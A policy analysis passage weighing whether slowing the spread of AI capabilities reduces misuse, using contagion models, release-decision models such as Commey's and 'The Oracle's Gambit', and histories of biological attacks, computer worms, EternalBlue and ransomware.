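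A quick reaction makes slower spread much less valuable because it already prevents most of the harm. Slower spread still helps somewhat, even against attackers this active, because fewer people are able to attack during the weeks when the weakness is known but not yet fixed.

Evidence from software flaws suggests that three months is an optimistic reaction time. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected public records of 3,758 flaws that attackers had used, and found a dated fix for only 590. In the 59 cases where the records clearly put the fix after the first sign of exploitation, the median gap was 7.6 days. But a fix protects people only once they install it. The security company Bitsight (2024) found that organisations took 175 days to deal with half of all detected cases of flaws known to be under attack, compared with 621 days for other flaws, so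 attacks evidently do speed up the response.

Defenders also can't start responding to a first attack until somebody notices it. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used data from 11 million computers to find 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before public disclosure. These secret attacks lasted 312 days on average, though that was between 2008 and 2011, when attackers and defenders were both slower.

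After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by as much as 100,000 times. Bilge and Dumitras think the most likely reason is that other criminals reused exploits that had already worked in real attacks. Since disclosure prompts copying as well as repair, slower spread is worth most if attackers copy exploits faster than defenders repair the flaws.

Statisticians describe imitation with a *self-exciting* or Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. *A review of mechanistic and data-driven models of terrorism and radicalization* (2019) writes the attack rate as λ(t) = μ(t) + Σ v(t − tᵢ), where μ is the background rate and v is the extra rate, fading over time, due to an earlier attack at time tᵢ. If each attack directly inspires k others on average, and k is below 1, each spontaneous attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) attacks, including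 itself.

*Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings* (Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, 2015) estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States incited at least 0.30 more, through an effect lasting 13 days on average. If k is 0.3, each spontaneous attack leads to an average of 1.43 attacks, including itself, so preventing an actor-month is worth 43 per cent more than it would be without imitation.

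Slower spread prevents even more attacks if only capable people can copy. Suppose 2,400 people are capable and each attack inspires an average of k = 0.6 others, so that a spontaneous attack leads to 2.5 attacks in all, including itself. Halving the number of capable people halves the number of spontaneous attacks and also lowers k to 0.3. Total attacks then fall by 71 per cent, instead of the 50 per cent they would fall if k stayed at 0.6. If k reaches 1, the series may continue until defenders stop it or the supply of willing attackers runs low. The date of the first attack then matters a great deal, even though that attack does little damage itself.

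The evidence that violent attacks spread this way is mixed. Diouane and Silver (2026), in *Modeling Perpetrators' Fate-to-Fate Contagion in Public Mass Shootings In The United States*, report that two replications using the data of Towers and colleagues found no contagion, which Towers attributes to how the replications grouped the dates. They also cite a study of shooters who imitated a particular predecessor, in which nearly 80 per cent attacked more than a year after their role model and the average gap was about eight years. Diouane and Silver suggest that long preparation makes such attacks less contagious in the short run, so a technology that shortens preparation might make them more contagious.

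Imitation probably matters more in crime for profit. *When severe violence becomes a script* cites research by the criminologist Ray Surette, who concludes that copying is more common in property crime, where the media supply usable instructions, than in violence, where few people have the motive. The surge in attacks after software flaws become public fits that pattern. So imitation makes slowing the spread of AI more valuable mostly for hacking and fraud, which are already closer to the per-actor structure.

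### Not knowing the attack rate or the structure

For a catastrophe that has never happened, the attack rate may be uncertain by a factor of a thousand. An analyst might give equal weight to two rates from the worked example, one in a million and one in a thousand per actor-month. At full spread, the chance of catastrophe is 2.8 per cent under the lower rate and almost 100 per cent under the higher, an average of 51.4 per cent. Halving the spread reduces the first figure to 1.4 per cent but leaves the second at almost 100 per cent, so the average falls only to 50.7 per cent.

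Another analyst might also put the probability of catastrophe at 51.4 per cent, but because of a known, moderate attack rate. The expected number of attacks, qM, is then about 0.72, and halving the spread lowers the probability to 30 per cent. That is a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with less than one for the first analyst. The benefit of delay therefore depends on more than the overall probability of catastrophe. It depends on how much probability an analyst assigns to moderate attack rates, where delay can change the outcome. This is why the four equally likely rates considered earlier, two of them moderate, gave a reduction of nearly eight points.

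After six months at full spread without a catastrophe, an analyst's belief in the higher rate should fall from 50 to 14 per cent, and after a year to under 0.1 per cent. At half the spread it should fall more slowly, to 29 per cent after six months and 3 per cent after a year, because fewer actors have had the chance to attack. A quiet period under tight restrictions is therefore weaker evidence of safety than the same period without them. Even so, it would be perverse to speed up the spread in order to learn faster, because if the rate is high, the analyst would find out through a catastrophe.

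Uncertainty about which structure applies has a different effect. We may not know whether the world, after one engineered outbreak, could stop the next, or whether a second group would add as many deaths again. Suppose the attack rate is 0.0001, so that qM is about 2.9, and each attack that counts costs $1 trillion. Halving the spread then saves an average of $1.44 trillion if harms add up, but $0.18 trillion if only the first attack counts.

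If the two models are given equal probability, the saving is $0.81 trillion, and 89 per cent of it comes from the model in which harms add up. Giving that model a 10 per cent probability raises the saving from $0.18 trillion to $0.31 trillion. People who defend slowing the spread of AI when attackers are frequent are therefore relying on attacks after the first to do damage too.

### Attackers whom restrictions delay differently

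A restriction might halve the number of amateurs and have no effect on a state agency. Suppose that five sophisticated groups have the capability from the first day, whatever the developer does, and that each carries out an average of 0.005 successful attacks a month. Over 24 months they account for 0.6 expected attacks. Opportunists join at 100 a month as before, each with an attack rate of 0.00001 a month, and account for another 0.29.

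For a first-attacker harm, the chance of catastrophe is 58.9 per cent. Halving the number of opportunists lowers it by 6.4 points, to 52.5 per cent. Without the sophisticated groups, the same measure would have lowered the chance by 11.6 points. The first reduction is 55 per cent of the second because 55 per cent is the chance that none of the five sophisticated groups succeeds before the defence date. Keeping out opportunists makes no difference if a sophisticated group has already caused the catastrophe. For fraud, the sophisticated groups don't reduce the benefit of the restriction, because a victim whom an opportunist would have robbed is better off whatever those groups do.

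Commey develops this division between attackers into a full model of whether a developer should release an AI system. Unlike the simple formulas, the model accounts for how a restriction also keeps the system from defenders and everyone with an innocent use for it.

The developer has finished a model and has four options for releasing it. Under *controlled access*, customers use it only through the developer's servers or by permission. With a *defender-first window*, selected defenders get it early and everyone can download it later. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards built in or with minimal restrictions.

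Under restriction, sophisticated attackers obtain an adequate substitute, by theft or otherwise, at a random time. They succeed at a constant rate λS, so their average wait is 1/λS. Ordinary defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software, obtain substitutes in the same way at a rate λD. In Commey's baseline, λS is 0.95 a year and λD is 0.70 a year, so the average waits are about 13 and 17 months.

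Opportunistic attackers do not search. Their misuse results from a model's release and causes a steady amount of harm to society each year. In the baseline, controlled access leaves 4 per cent of that misuse. Safeguards on published weights deter 62 per cent of it, though sophisticated attackers remove them. The opportunists thus follow the per-actor structure, while the harm from sophisticated attackers depends on when they get in.

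#### When restriction favours the attacker

Commey's first result, *access inversion*, compares how long attackers and defenders have the capability under restriction. The model discounts the future at a rate ρ, so later access counts for less. On average over the random waiting time, a group that gains access at rate λ receives λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted access it would have had with immediate release. With ρ at 0.35, sophisticated attackers get 73 per cent and ordinary defenders 67 per cent.

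This fraction always rises with λ, so restriction gives attackers more access than defenders exactly when λS is greater than λD. Commey acknowledges that the algebra is elementary, but it identifies the quantity on which a claim to be "buying time" depends, since withholding a model may give more of that time to attackers than to defenders.

A related result is how much immediate release raises each group's chance of having the capability by a later date. The increase is small for a group that would have found a substitute anyway. After one year in the baseline, it is 39 percentage points for sophisticated attackers, 50 for defenders, and nearly 100 for opportunists, who would have had almost no chance of finding a substitute by themselves. With other numbers, sophisticated attackers can gain more than defenders. If λS is 0.2 and λD is 1.5, their gain is 3.7 times as large.

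So access inversion is not by itself an argument for release. Attackers may do more damage with the model than defenders can prevent with it, there may be many opportunists, and nobody can recall published weights.

#### The threshold for release

Commey combines these considerations in a simplified version of the model, where harm is proportional to capability. Suppose that control would be better than release if sophisticated attackers never found a substitute. θ is control's yearly advantage in that case, as a fraction of the harm these attackers would do each year if they had the model. Control's advantage shrinks as λS rises, because the attackers have the capability more of the time anyway. Release becomes better once λS/(λS + ρ) exceeds θ, or equivalently once λS exceeds ρθ/(1 − θ).

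If θ is 0.6, for example, the threshold is 0.525 a year. Control is then better than release if sophisticated attackers need more than about 23 months on average to find a substitute, and worse if they need less. When θ is 1 or more, which could happen if opportunistic misuse were severe or irreversible losses were large, control is better however quickly attackers find substitutes. When θ is zero or negative, release is better even if they never find one. More productive volunteer defenders lower the threshold, provided that release reaches enough of them.

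This rule combines both structures. The term θ includes all opportunistic misuse, since every additional opportunist adds harm. Sophisticated attackers affect the decision only until they find a substitute.

#### Whether defenders deploy in time

A defender-first window works only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before sophisticated attackers find a substitute and before the window closes. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

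μ/(μ + λS) × (1 − exp(−(μ + λS)τ)).

The fraction in front is the chance that the defender wins a race with no time limit, and the bracket accounts for the limit. In Commey's example, defenders are slow and need two years on average (μ = 0.5), while attackers are fast and need three months (λS = 4). A one-year window then succeeds about 11 per cent of the time. Making it longer barely helps, because even with no time limit the defender would win only one time in nine. With the baseline rates, where defenders need under five months and attackers need 13 months, a one-year window succeeds about 70 per cent of the time.

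The formula suits a first-attacker harm best. It counts a defender who finishes a week after the attacker gets in as a failure, which is reasonable if the attacker strikes at once and does nearly all the damage. But when theft or extortion goes on for years, protection that is a week late prevents nearly as much harm as protection that is on time.

#### Which policy comes out best

Commey compares all four policies using a version of the model in which a wide capability gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. This version also includes the benefits of open access, the losses from delay and the one-time losses from an irreversible release. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs and records which policy gives the highest welfare in each.

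| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations where it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Defender-first window | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The inputs are illustrative and the welfare units are arbitrary. The shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the range that Commey allowed for each input. Controlled access is best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3 per cent with wider ones, where safeguarded open weights are best in 33.4 per cent. The baseline's best window lasts 1.72 years, close to the model's two-year maximum, so Commey warns against reading it as a recommendation.

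How the shares change with the model's assumptions is more informative than the shares themselves. Controlled access wins 2.5 per cent of the time in the quarter of the range with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.2 per cent in the quarter with the most. Faster substitution by sophisticated attackers has a smaller effect, lowering its share from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent. In this model, the case for keeping a system closed therefore depends more on opportunistic misuse than on sophisticated attackers, partly because Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers always find a substitute eventually. The benefits of openness matter about as much as opportunistic misuse. As they increase across their range, the share of controlled access falls from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent.

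The model's weakest part for present purposes is its treatment of catastrophe. It assumes that sophisticated attackers do harm at a steady rate for as long as they have the capability, with no single event after which further attacks add no harm. This matters less than it seems in the simplified version, because a one-time loss L at the moment of access has the same discounted value as a permanent loss of ρL a year from then on. However, defenders who catch up later can offset a continuing loss but cannot undo a one-time loss such as a pandemic.

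The discount rate of 0.35 a year is harder to justify. It makes a catastrophe three years away count for about a third as much as one today, so postponing it looks very attractive even if nobody uses the time to prepare. Commey keeps this rate fixed in all 2,048 combinations. The model also excludes shocks that reach everyone at once, such as a leak that puts the weights online for both attackers and defenders.

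Commey lists six quantities that someone would have to measure before applying the model to a real release, including how long sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and how many attackers could act only if access were easy. The gap between the release dates of closed and open models doesn't measure how long finding a substitute takes, though people often cite it as evidence. An attacker may steal a model long before anyone publishes its equal, or may still lack the computers to run the open model long after its release.

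### The Oracle's Gambit

A second model from July 2026, *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), covers the defender-first window in more detail. It is a Stackelberg game between an AI laboratory, a defender and an attacker, in which the laboratory commits to a move first and the others respond. The laboratory can release its new AI model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender alone for a chosen number of weeks.

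The other two then race to exploit or patch one or more newly introduced software flaws over 48 one-week rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, and can then use it in every remaining round. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take nine weeks to install. The attacker can also study a shipped patch to learn what it fixes. Each step's weekly chance of success depends on the AI model the player is using.

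Those probabilities are estimates from a language model, and nobody has measured them. Landolt and colleagues assigned OpenAI's GPT-5.1 five expert roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer, and supplied benchmark results and the developers' own reports for each role. GPT-5.1 then rated five AI models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. The estimated weekly chance of building an exploit was 4 per cent with GPT-4o and 26 per cent with Mythos Preview. The estimated weekly chance of writing a patch was 9 and 31 per cent respectively.

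Each player's average time is the sum of the expected waits at each step. When both use Mythos Preview, the attacker has a working exploit after about 7 weeks and the defender ships a patch after about 10. During the window, when the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes nearly 12 weeks, so the defender finishes first on average.

When both sides in the game use the same model, and that model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changes. Landolt and colleagues attribute this to the defender's longer list of tasks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because at the panel's rates for GPT-4o the defender still finishes first, in about 35 weeks compared with the attacker's 39. The attacker is faster only with the later models, because the panel thinks that models have improved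 more at building exploits than at patching.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, with two flaws, the laboratory's best choice is a window of 24 weeks. This lowers the frequency of attacks to 0.27, from 0.34 under immediate release. To test the result, Landolt and colleagues used a version with one flaw and redrew the panel's estimates 150 times for each of the four steps between successive models. Some window was better than immediate release in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws, although the median length of the best window for Mythos Preview was only 12 weeks.

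This supports having a window more firmly than it supports any particular length. The length depends on what a week's delay costs the laboratory. Landolt and colleagues could not observe that cost, so they set it at a convenient value. The redrawn estimates reflect only the disagreement within the panel, which was one language model playing five roles and probably disagreed less than five people would. The analysis also assumes that the defender can see exactly how far the attacker has got, which favours the defender, and that the attacker cares only about damage and not about cost, which favours the attacker.

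The largest difference from Commey is that in this game the laboratory's barrier keeps the new model from the attacker for the full 24 weeks. At Commey's baseline rate, a sophisticated attacker would have a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute within that time, and at the faster rate in the 11 per cent example, an 84 per cent chance. The 24-week window would still help if attackers could find substitutes during it, but Landolt and colleagues calculated its value on the assumption that they cannot.

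Their game also has a single attacker, so it cannot show the effect of slower spread among many attackers. It models repeated, repairable harm, with damage that builds up week by week and declines as users install the patch. A laboratory deciding whether to release a model that could help design a pathogen would learn little from it. For software, the conclusion has some support from outside the game. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, while the share that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

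## What past biological and cyber attacks show

The value of a delay depends on how soon capable actors attack and whether later attackers add to the harm. Past biological and cyber attacks offer some evidence on both. Hardly anyone with the skill to carry out a biological attack has ever done so, and the groups most eager to attack have lacked that skill. Far more people have been capable of cyber attacks, and a few attacked within weeks of getting what they needed.

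### Biological attacks

In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee religious commune in Oregon contaminated restaurant salad bars with salmonella, a common cause of food poisoning. They hoped to keep other residents from voting in a county election. The attack made 751 people ill and killed nobody. Health officials first suspected poor hygiene among restaurant staff, and learned that the contamination was deliberate only a year later, when the commune's leader accused some of his followers. Thousands of medical laboratory workers could have done the same, but such attacks have remained very rare.

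Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, wanted to kill on a far larger scale. It had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on weapons, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. After a humiliating defeat in the 1990 parliamentary election, the cult tried to make botulinum toxin, a poison that bacteria produce, and later anthrax. Members sprayed what they made near American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, not even the cult members who accidentally exposed themselves.

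Much of this history comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), whose researchers interviewed senior cult members in prison. The most likely explanation for the failure is that the cult never obtained a harmful strain of either bacterium. Bleek thinks it would probably have failed at a later step anyway. The head of the programme had trained in virology and lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, the former US Navy secretary who led the study, said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." Danzig added that someone with the right training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe.

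Aum succeeded with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin in 1992 and 1993, killed people with it within about two years, and released it in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing about a dozen. So the cult was willing to kill throughout its biological programme and lacked only the skill. Its leader concluded from the biological failures that Americans had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like Aum into wasting their time.

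The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 were sent by a researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, who had worked with anthrax for many years and died before any trial. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. Many hoax letters followed, but none contained real anthrax. Apparently, many people wanted to imitate the attack but none of them could.

Al-Qaeda also made a "mildly serious effort" to obtain anthrax, according to the arms-control scholar Leitenberg (2018) in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism*. It paid a Pakistani microbiologist to buy equipment and a dangerous strain, without success. The man it put in charge of the work, a former army medical technician, achieved nothing.

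States have known how to make biological weapons for decades but have seldom used them. The clearest exception is Japan, whose army used them in China during the Second World War. By 2018, American intelligence had lowered its estimate of the number of countries with biological weapons programmes to perhaps six. Leitenberg found no case in which people or materials from such a programme, past or present, had reached terrorists. Material has leaked from chemical weapons programmes, however. A Soviet chemist, one of the few who made the most advanced nerve agents, gave a vial to a criminal gang, which used it to murder a businessman.

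*Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, defines a threat by the actors behind it, their intentions and their capabilities. In biology, almost no actor has had both strong intentions and real capabilities. Leitenberg complains that official risk assessments simulated the spread of high-quality germ weapons over cities under millions of combinations of wind and weather, but left out the question of who could make such weapons. In terms of the first-attacker formula, they estimated the loss L but not the number of capable actors or the attack rate.

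Far more people have been able to carry out a biological attack than have done so, and the attack rate can be roughly estimated. Sotos counted about 180,000 people who frequently publish papers on genetic techniques. If 100,000 people could have carried out something like the anthrax letters at any time in the 25 years that Leitenberg reviews, they had that capability for a total of 30 million actor-months. Only one of them is known to have attacked successfully, so the attack rate would be one in 30 million per month, a thirtieth of the lowest rate in the worked example.

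This estimate is very uncertain. One attack in 25 years is consistent with an underlying average of five or six over the same period, which would raise the rate to about one per five million actor-months. The number of capable people matters even more. If only 1,000 people had the expertise to prepare the 2001 letters, the rate was one per 300,000. The rate is still low if plots are counted as well as successful attacks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*, mentioned earlier, counts 89 biological plots, and even if skilled scientists had been behind all of them, that would be one plot per 340,000 actor-months.

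### Contagious and non-contagious agents

Anthrax and botulinum toxin do not spread from person to person, and food poisoning rarely sets off a long chain of infections, so the harm in all these cases was limited to the people the attackers reached directly. These attacks fit the per-actor model, even though there were very few actors.

Chemical attacks by the Islamic State, the jihadist group that held parts of Iraq and Syria, followed the same pattern. In 2015 it became the first non-state group to produce a chemical weapon of that class since Aum made sarin, when it succeeded in making mustard gas. By October 2017 private analysts had attributed 76 chemical attacks to it, most involving chlorine or an unspecified chemical. Leitenberg thinks the count may be much too high and notes that casualties were very low. Repeating such attacks adds to the harm slowly.

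No terrorist group has released a germ that spread widely from person to person. The nearest evidence comes from accidents. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, nearly all of them downwind of the building, before the outbreak ended. In 1977, an influenza strain almost identical to strains from around 1950 appeared in China and the Soviet Union and spread worldwide. Many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, because a virus circulating naturally for 27 years would have changed much more.

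The 1977 outbreak is also the best historical illustration of why a second release might add little. It mostly infected people under about 25, because older people had been exposed to similar strains before 1957 and were largely immune. If someone had released the same virus again a few years later, most of the world would have been protected. This gives the first-attacker model some support for repeated releases of the same pathogen, but the immunity would not have protected people against a different one.

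Past attackers' choice of weapon is weak evidence of how likely someone is to release a contagious germ. Most had limited aims. The Rajneeshees wanted to win an election, and a pandemic would not have helped them. States also have reason to fear that an epidemic would reach their own people. The Soviet Union prepared smallpox as a weapon but never used it. Aum is the worrying exception, because its leader came to believe that the cult should hasten the apocalypse, and contagion would not deter a group with that belief.

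### Computer worms before 2009

A *worm* is malicious software that copies itself from computer to computer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) reviews a dataset of major cyberattacks from 1998 to 2023 that includes 17 worms. Thirteen of them appeared between 1999 and 2004. Individual hackers released at least three of these thirteen, and probably eight. An organised group released one, and the culprits behind the other four are unknown.

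Writing a worm did not take long in the early 2000s. ILOVEYOU, which spread by email in 2000 and corrupted documents, took one person an estimated two weeks to write and infected around 50 million computers. Sasser, released in 2004, took two months. The hackers' motives were often slight compared with those of terrorists. Some wanted to wreck things, and others seem to have wanted to prove their skill.

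Halstead and Righetti count between four and nine destructive worms written by individuals from 1998 to 2005. If 100,000 people could have written one at any time in those eight years, the attack rate per person was between one in 2.4 million and one in 1.1 million per month. That is 12 to 27 times the rate for biologists under the same assumption about how many people were capable. Even at that rate, almost nobody who could attack did, but there were enough capable people to produce a destructive worm every year or two.

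Later worms clearly added to the harm, since each found new victims or hit the old ones again. The amount of harm each one did is much less certain. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion, and the dataset lists $65 billion because its compiler chose the highest figure available. Counts of attacks and infected computers are better evidence than the dollar figures.

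The attacks also led to the defences that ended them. Microsoft began issuing security updates on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly because of worms. In 2004 it changed the default settings for updates in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5 to 90 per cent. Email filters removed most of the messages that the early worms depended on. The dataset contains no major worm by an individual after 2004. The defence date for simple worms therefore came about five years after Melissa, the first in the dataset. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this history in favour of resilience.

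Organised groups could still spread worms for a while. Conficker, a worm made by a Ukrainian criminal gang, infected about 10 million computers from 2008 onwards. It spread so far that security researchers worldwide were soon watching it, and the gang never used the infected computers for a major attack. No new worm entered the dataset for nearly nine years after Conficker.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

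An *exploit* is code that takes advantage of a software flaw. By 2012 the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, had one called EternalBlue that gave an intruder full control of a Windows computer without the user having to click on anything. NSA analysts had reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw and writing the code. The agency used EternalBlue for espionage for at least five years without causing mass damage.

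A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole EternalBlue along with other NSA tools. Early in 2017 the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March. On 14 April the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for anyone to download. This was close to a natural experiment, because a capability that few organisations in the world could have built became freely available to everyone on a known date, with no change to the code.

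WannaCry, which the United States attributes to North Korea, struck on 12 May, 28 days after the leak. It encrypted the files on infected computers and demanded a ransom. NotPetya, the work of Russian state hackers, struck on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. (Halstead and Righetti say both came within two months, but by their own dates NotPetya took longer.) Both groups had begun work before the leak. Security researchers had found an early version of WannaCry in February that had no means of spreading, and the Russian hackers had been working on NotPetya since December. EternalBlue gave the groups a means of spreading their malware that they had either lacked or held back.

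The patch was 59 days old when WannaCry struck and 105 days old when NotPetya did. About 400 million computers were vulnerable before its release, and many of their owners had still not installed it when the attacks came. Defenders' one-month head start over the public leak was too short, which fits Bitsight's evidence that organisations are slow to deal with known flaws. NotPetya also collected passwords from the machines it infected and used them to break into other machines on the same network, including patched ones.

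#### How much damage the worms did

WannaCry infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours and then nearly stopped because its code contained a *kill switch*. Before encrypting anything, the worm checked whether a web page existed at a certain nonsensical address, and if so it left the files alone. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed the address in the code and registered it for a small fee. The worm still encrypted files on some machines that could not reach the new page. Nobody outside the group that wrote the worm knows why the switch was there, but Hutchins has suggested that the worm escaped before it was finished.

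Halstead and Righetti put WannaCry's damage at $1 billion to $4 billion, with $1 billion as their best guess. They extrapolated the $1 billion figure from losses at English hospitals and have little confidence in it. They put NotPetya's damage at roughly $10 billion, relying mainly on an academic study that found $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies and $7.3 billion in revenue lost by those companies' customers. A cruder estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim that the worm cost the country 0.5% of its GDP, gives $2.6 billion worldwide.

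Both worms could have done much more damage. The attackers aimed NotPetya at Ukraine by hiding it in accounting software that 80 per cent of Ukrainian firms used, and it spread only within the networks it entered. It reached the rest of the world through multinationals with Ukrainian offices, such as the shipping company Maersk. WannaCry was doubling about every 1.2 hours when Hutchins stopped it. At that pace, it would have infected 2 million computers after four more hours and 24 million after eight. If damage rose in proportion, the cost would have been $21 billion after four hours and $210 billion after eight.

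Nothing doubles for long, however. As a worm spreads, it finds fewer uninfected machines, and companies start pulling out cables. A business that has already shut down because a tenth of its computers are wrecked does not lose ten times as much when the rest go too. Halstead and Righetti therefore compared several methods:

| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreading for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to over $3 trillion |
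| NotPetya's reported cost to Ukraine, scaled to the world economy | $408 billion |
| Replacing 5 per cent of the world's computers | $25 billion |
| Three scenarios for a similar worm by the insurer Lloyd's | $85 billion to $193 billion |

They conclude that the worst versions of these worms could have cost on the order of $100 billion in 2017. The third figure seems to be wrong, since replacing 100 million computers at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion, but this doesn't change the conclusion.

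#### Who used the leaked exploit

NotPetya did about ten times as much damage as WannaCry. WannaCry had been headline news for six weeks, but many machines were still vulnerable to the same exploit when NotPetya used it. This rules out a pure first-attacker structure for worms of that size. A worst-case worm would come closer to one, because it might leave few vulnerable machines for the next worm. But people rebuild computers, and a later worm that uses a different flaw can wreck them again.

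More surprisingly, no individual hacker released a worm comparable to WannaCry in the three months or so before patching made EternalBlue much less useful, even though anyone could download the exploit. Halstead and Righetti think there are about a million hobbyist hackers and 10,000 to 100,000 individual professionals. Given the earlier worms, some of them would surely have been willing. One unidentified developer came close with EternalRocks, a worm that appeared about a month after the leak and used seven of the NSA's tools, compared with WannaCry's two. It carried nothing destructive, and its developer shut it down within weeks after journalists noticed it.

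The best explanation is that turning an exploit into a working worm within three months was still too hard for most individuals. Even North Korea's state hackers made many errors in WannaCry. On Halstead and Righetti's rough assumptions, building the rest of that worm took between three months and two years of one hacker's time. The leak removed the hardest step for everyone, but groups that could already do all the other steps benefited first.

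Delaying access for amateurs would therefore have prevented little of the damage in 2017. A later leak would have prevented more, because more computers would have had the patch. But it might not have reduced the damage from NotPetya, whose creators may have obtained the NSA's exploits in February, two months before the public did. That possibility illustrates Commey's point that withholding something mainly delays those who cannot get it another way.

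Russia may also have had exploits of its own and preferred to keep them for espionage, since an exploit loses most of its value once everyone has seen it. A leaked exploit would soon be worthless anyway, so Russia lost nothing by using it in a worm. If that is right, the leak raised Russia's attack rate but did not give it the ability to attack.

Neither Russia nor North Korea seems to have released a comparable worm since NotPetya and WannaCry. Both had good reasons to stop, unrelated to whether they could do it again. NotPetya did considerable damage inside Russia. WannaCry brought in about $250,000 in ransom payments, whereas North Korea stole $81 million in a single targeted attack on Bangladesh's central bank.

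### Attacks after a flaw becomes public

Worms are rare, and most harm from hacking comes from many smaller attacks. The evidence favours a per-actor model for these, because attacks multiply once a flaw becomes public and more people can exploit it. In *Before We Knew It*, the fuller account of their study of 18 secretly exploited flaws, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found that the increase ranged from twofold to 100,000-fold.

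Before disclosure, the attackers were few and mostly careful. Fifteen of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers in the study, and several had affected only one. Someone with a secret exploit has a reason to use it sparingly, because every extra victim makes discovery more likely. Disclosure removes that reason, and new attackers arrive quickly. Among the flaws disclosed from 2008 to 2011 that attackers went on to use, Bilge and Dumitras found that exploits for 42 per cent appeared within 30 days of disclosure. Attacks also continued, with antivirus software still detecting more than half of the threats linked to the 18 flaws when the study ended.

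The 100,000-fold figure overstates the rise in harm. Bilge and Dumitras measured attacks before disclosure by counting downloads of malicious programs, and attacks afterwards by counting antivirus detections. Counting downloads misses exploits hidden in documents such as PDFs, which were increasingly common at the time, so the starting figure is probably too low. Antivirus software also often stops the attacks it detects, and a secret attack on one defence contractor may do more damage than thousands of blocked attempts on home computers. The increase is strong evidence that attacks multiply with the number of attackers, but weaker evidence that losses multiply at the same rate.

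Ransomware gives a more direct view of individual attackers. In the larger gangs, a core group writes the software and *affiliates* use it to break into companies in return for a share of the ransom. In February 2024 police seized the servers of LockBit, then the most active of these gangs. Britain's National Crime Agency identified 194 affiliates. Of these, 148 had prepared attacks, 119 had negotiated with victims, and about 80 appeared to have received money. Between June 2022 and the seizure, LockBit's affiliates prepared more than 7,000 attacks, an average of about 36 for each of the 194.

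About three quarters of these capable actors had at least prepared an attack, compared with perhaps one biologist in 100,000. Affiliates join a gang to carry out attacks, so their attack rate is high from the start. A restriction spares several companies, on average, for each recruit it keeps out of this kind of crime, but the most productive affiliates would probably be the hardest to keep out.

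Criminals who want money also have reasons to avoid an enormous attack. Russia rarely prosecutes hackers who leave Russians alone, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after the gang attacked an American fuel pipeline and caused a diplomatic crisis. BlackMatter, a later gang, announced that it would not attack certain sectors. Halstead and Righetti know of no case in which a criminal gang released a worm meant to damage as many computers as possible. More criminals with better tools should therefore mean many more moderate attacks, but only a slightly higher chance of a catastrophic one.

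### Gaps in the evidence

All of this rests on very few serious cases. Aum's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters are the only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and spread airborne biological weapons, and Bleek warns against generalising from a cult as strange as Aum. Since 2009 there have been two major worms, which appeared within seven weeks of each other and relied on the same leak.

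Some attempts have also gone unnoticed. Aum sprayed what it believed to be deadly germs in and around Tokyo several times between 1990 and 1993. Neighbours of one building complained of the smell, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack in 1995. If the cult had lost interest in 1994, its biological attacks might still be unknown. Aum kept trying for years despite these failures, partly because it suffered no consequences. So the assumption that a failed attack alerts defenders, which improved the outlook in the earlier calculation, did not hold in the one long series of failed biological attacks we know about.

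The historical attack rate counts only successes, so unrecorded failures do not distort it. They still matter because AI might help people succeed in attacks that would otherwise fail. If there have been ten unrecorded failures for every known success, an AI model that made half of all attempts succeed would raise the attack rate more than fivefold, even if the number of attempts stayed the same.

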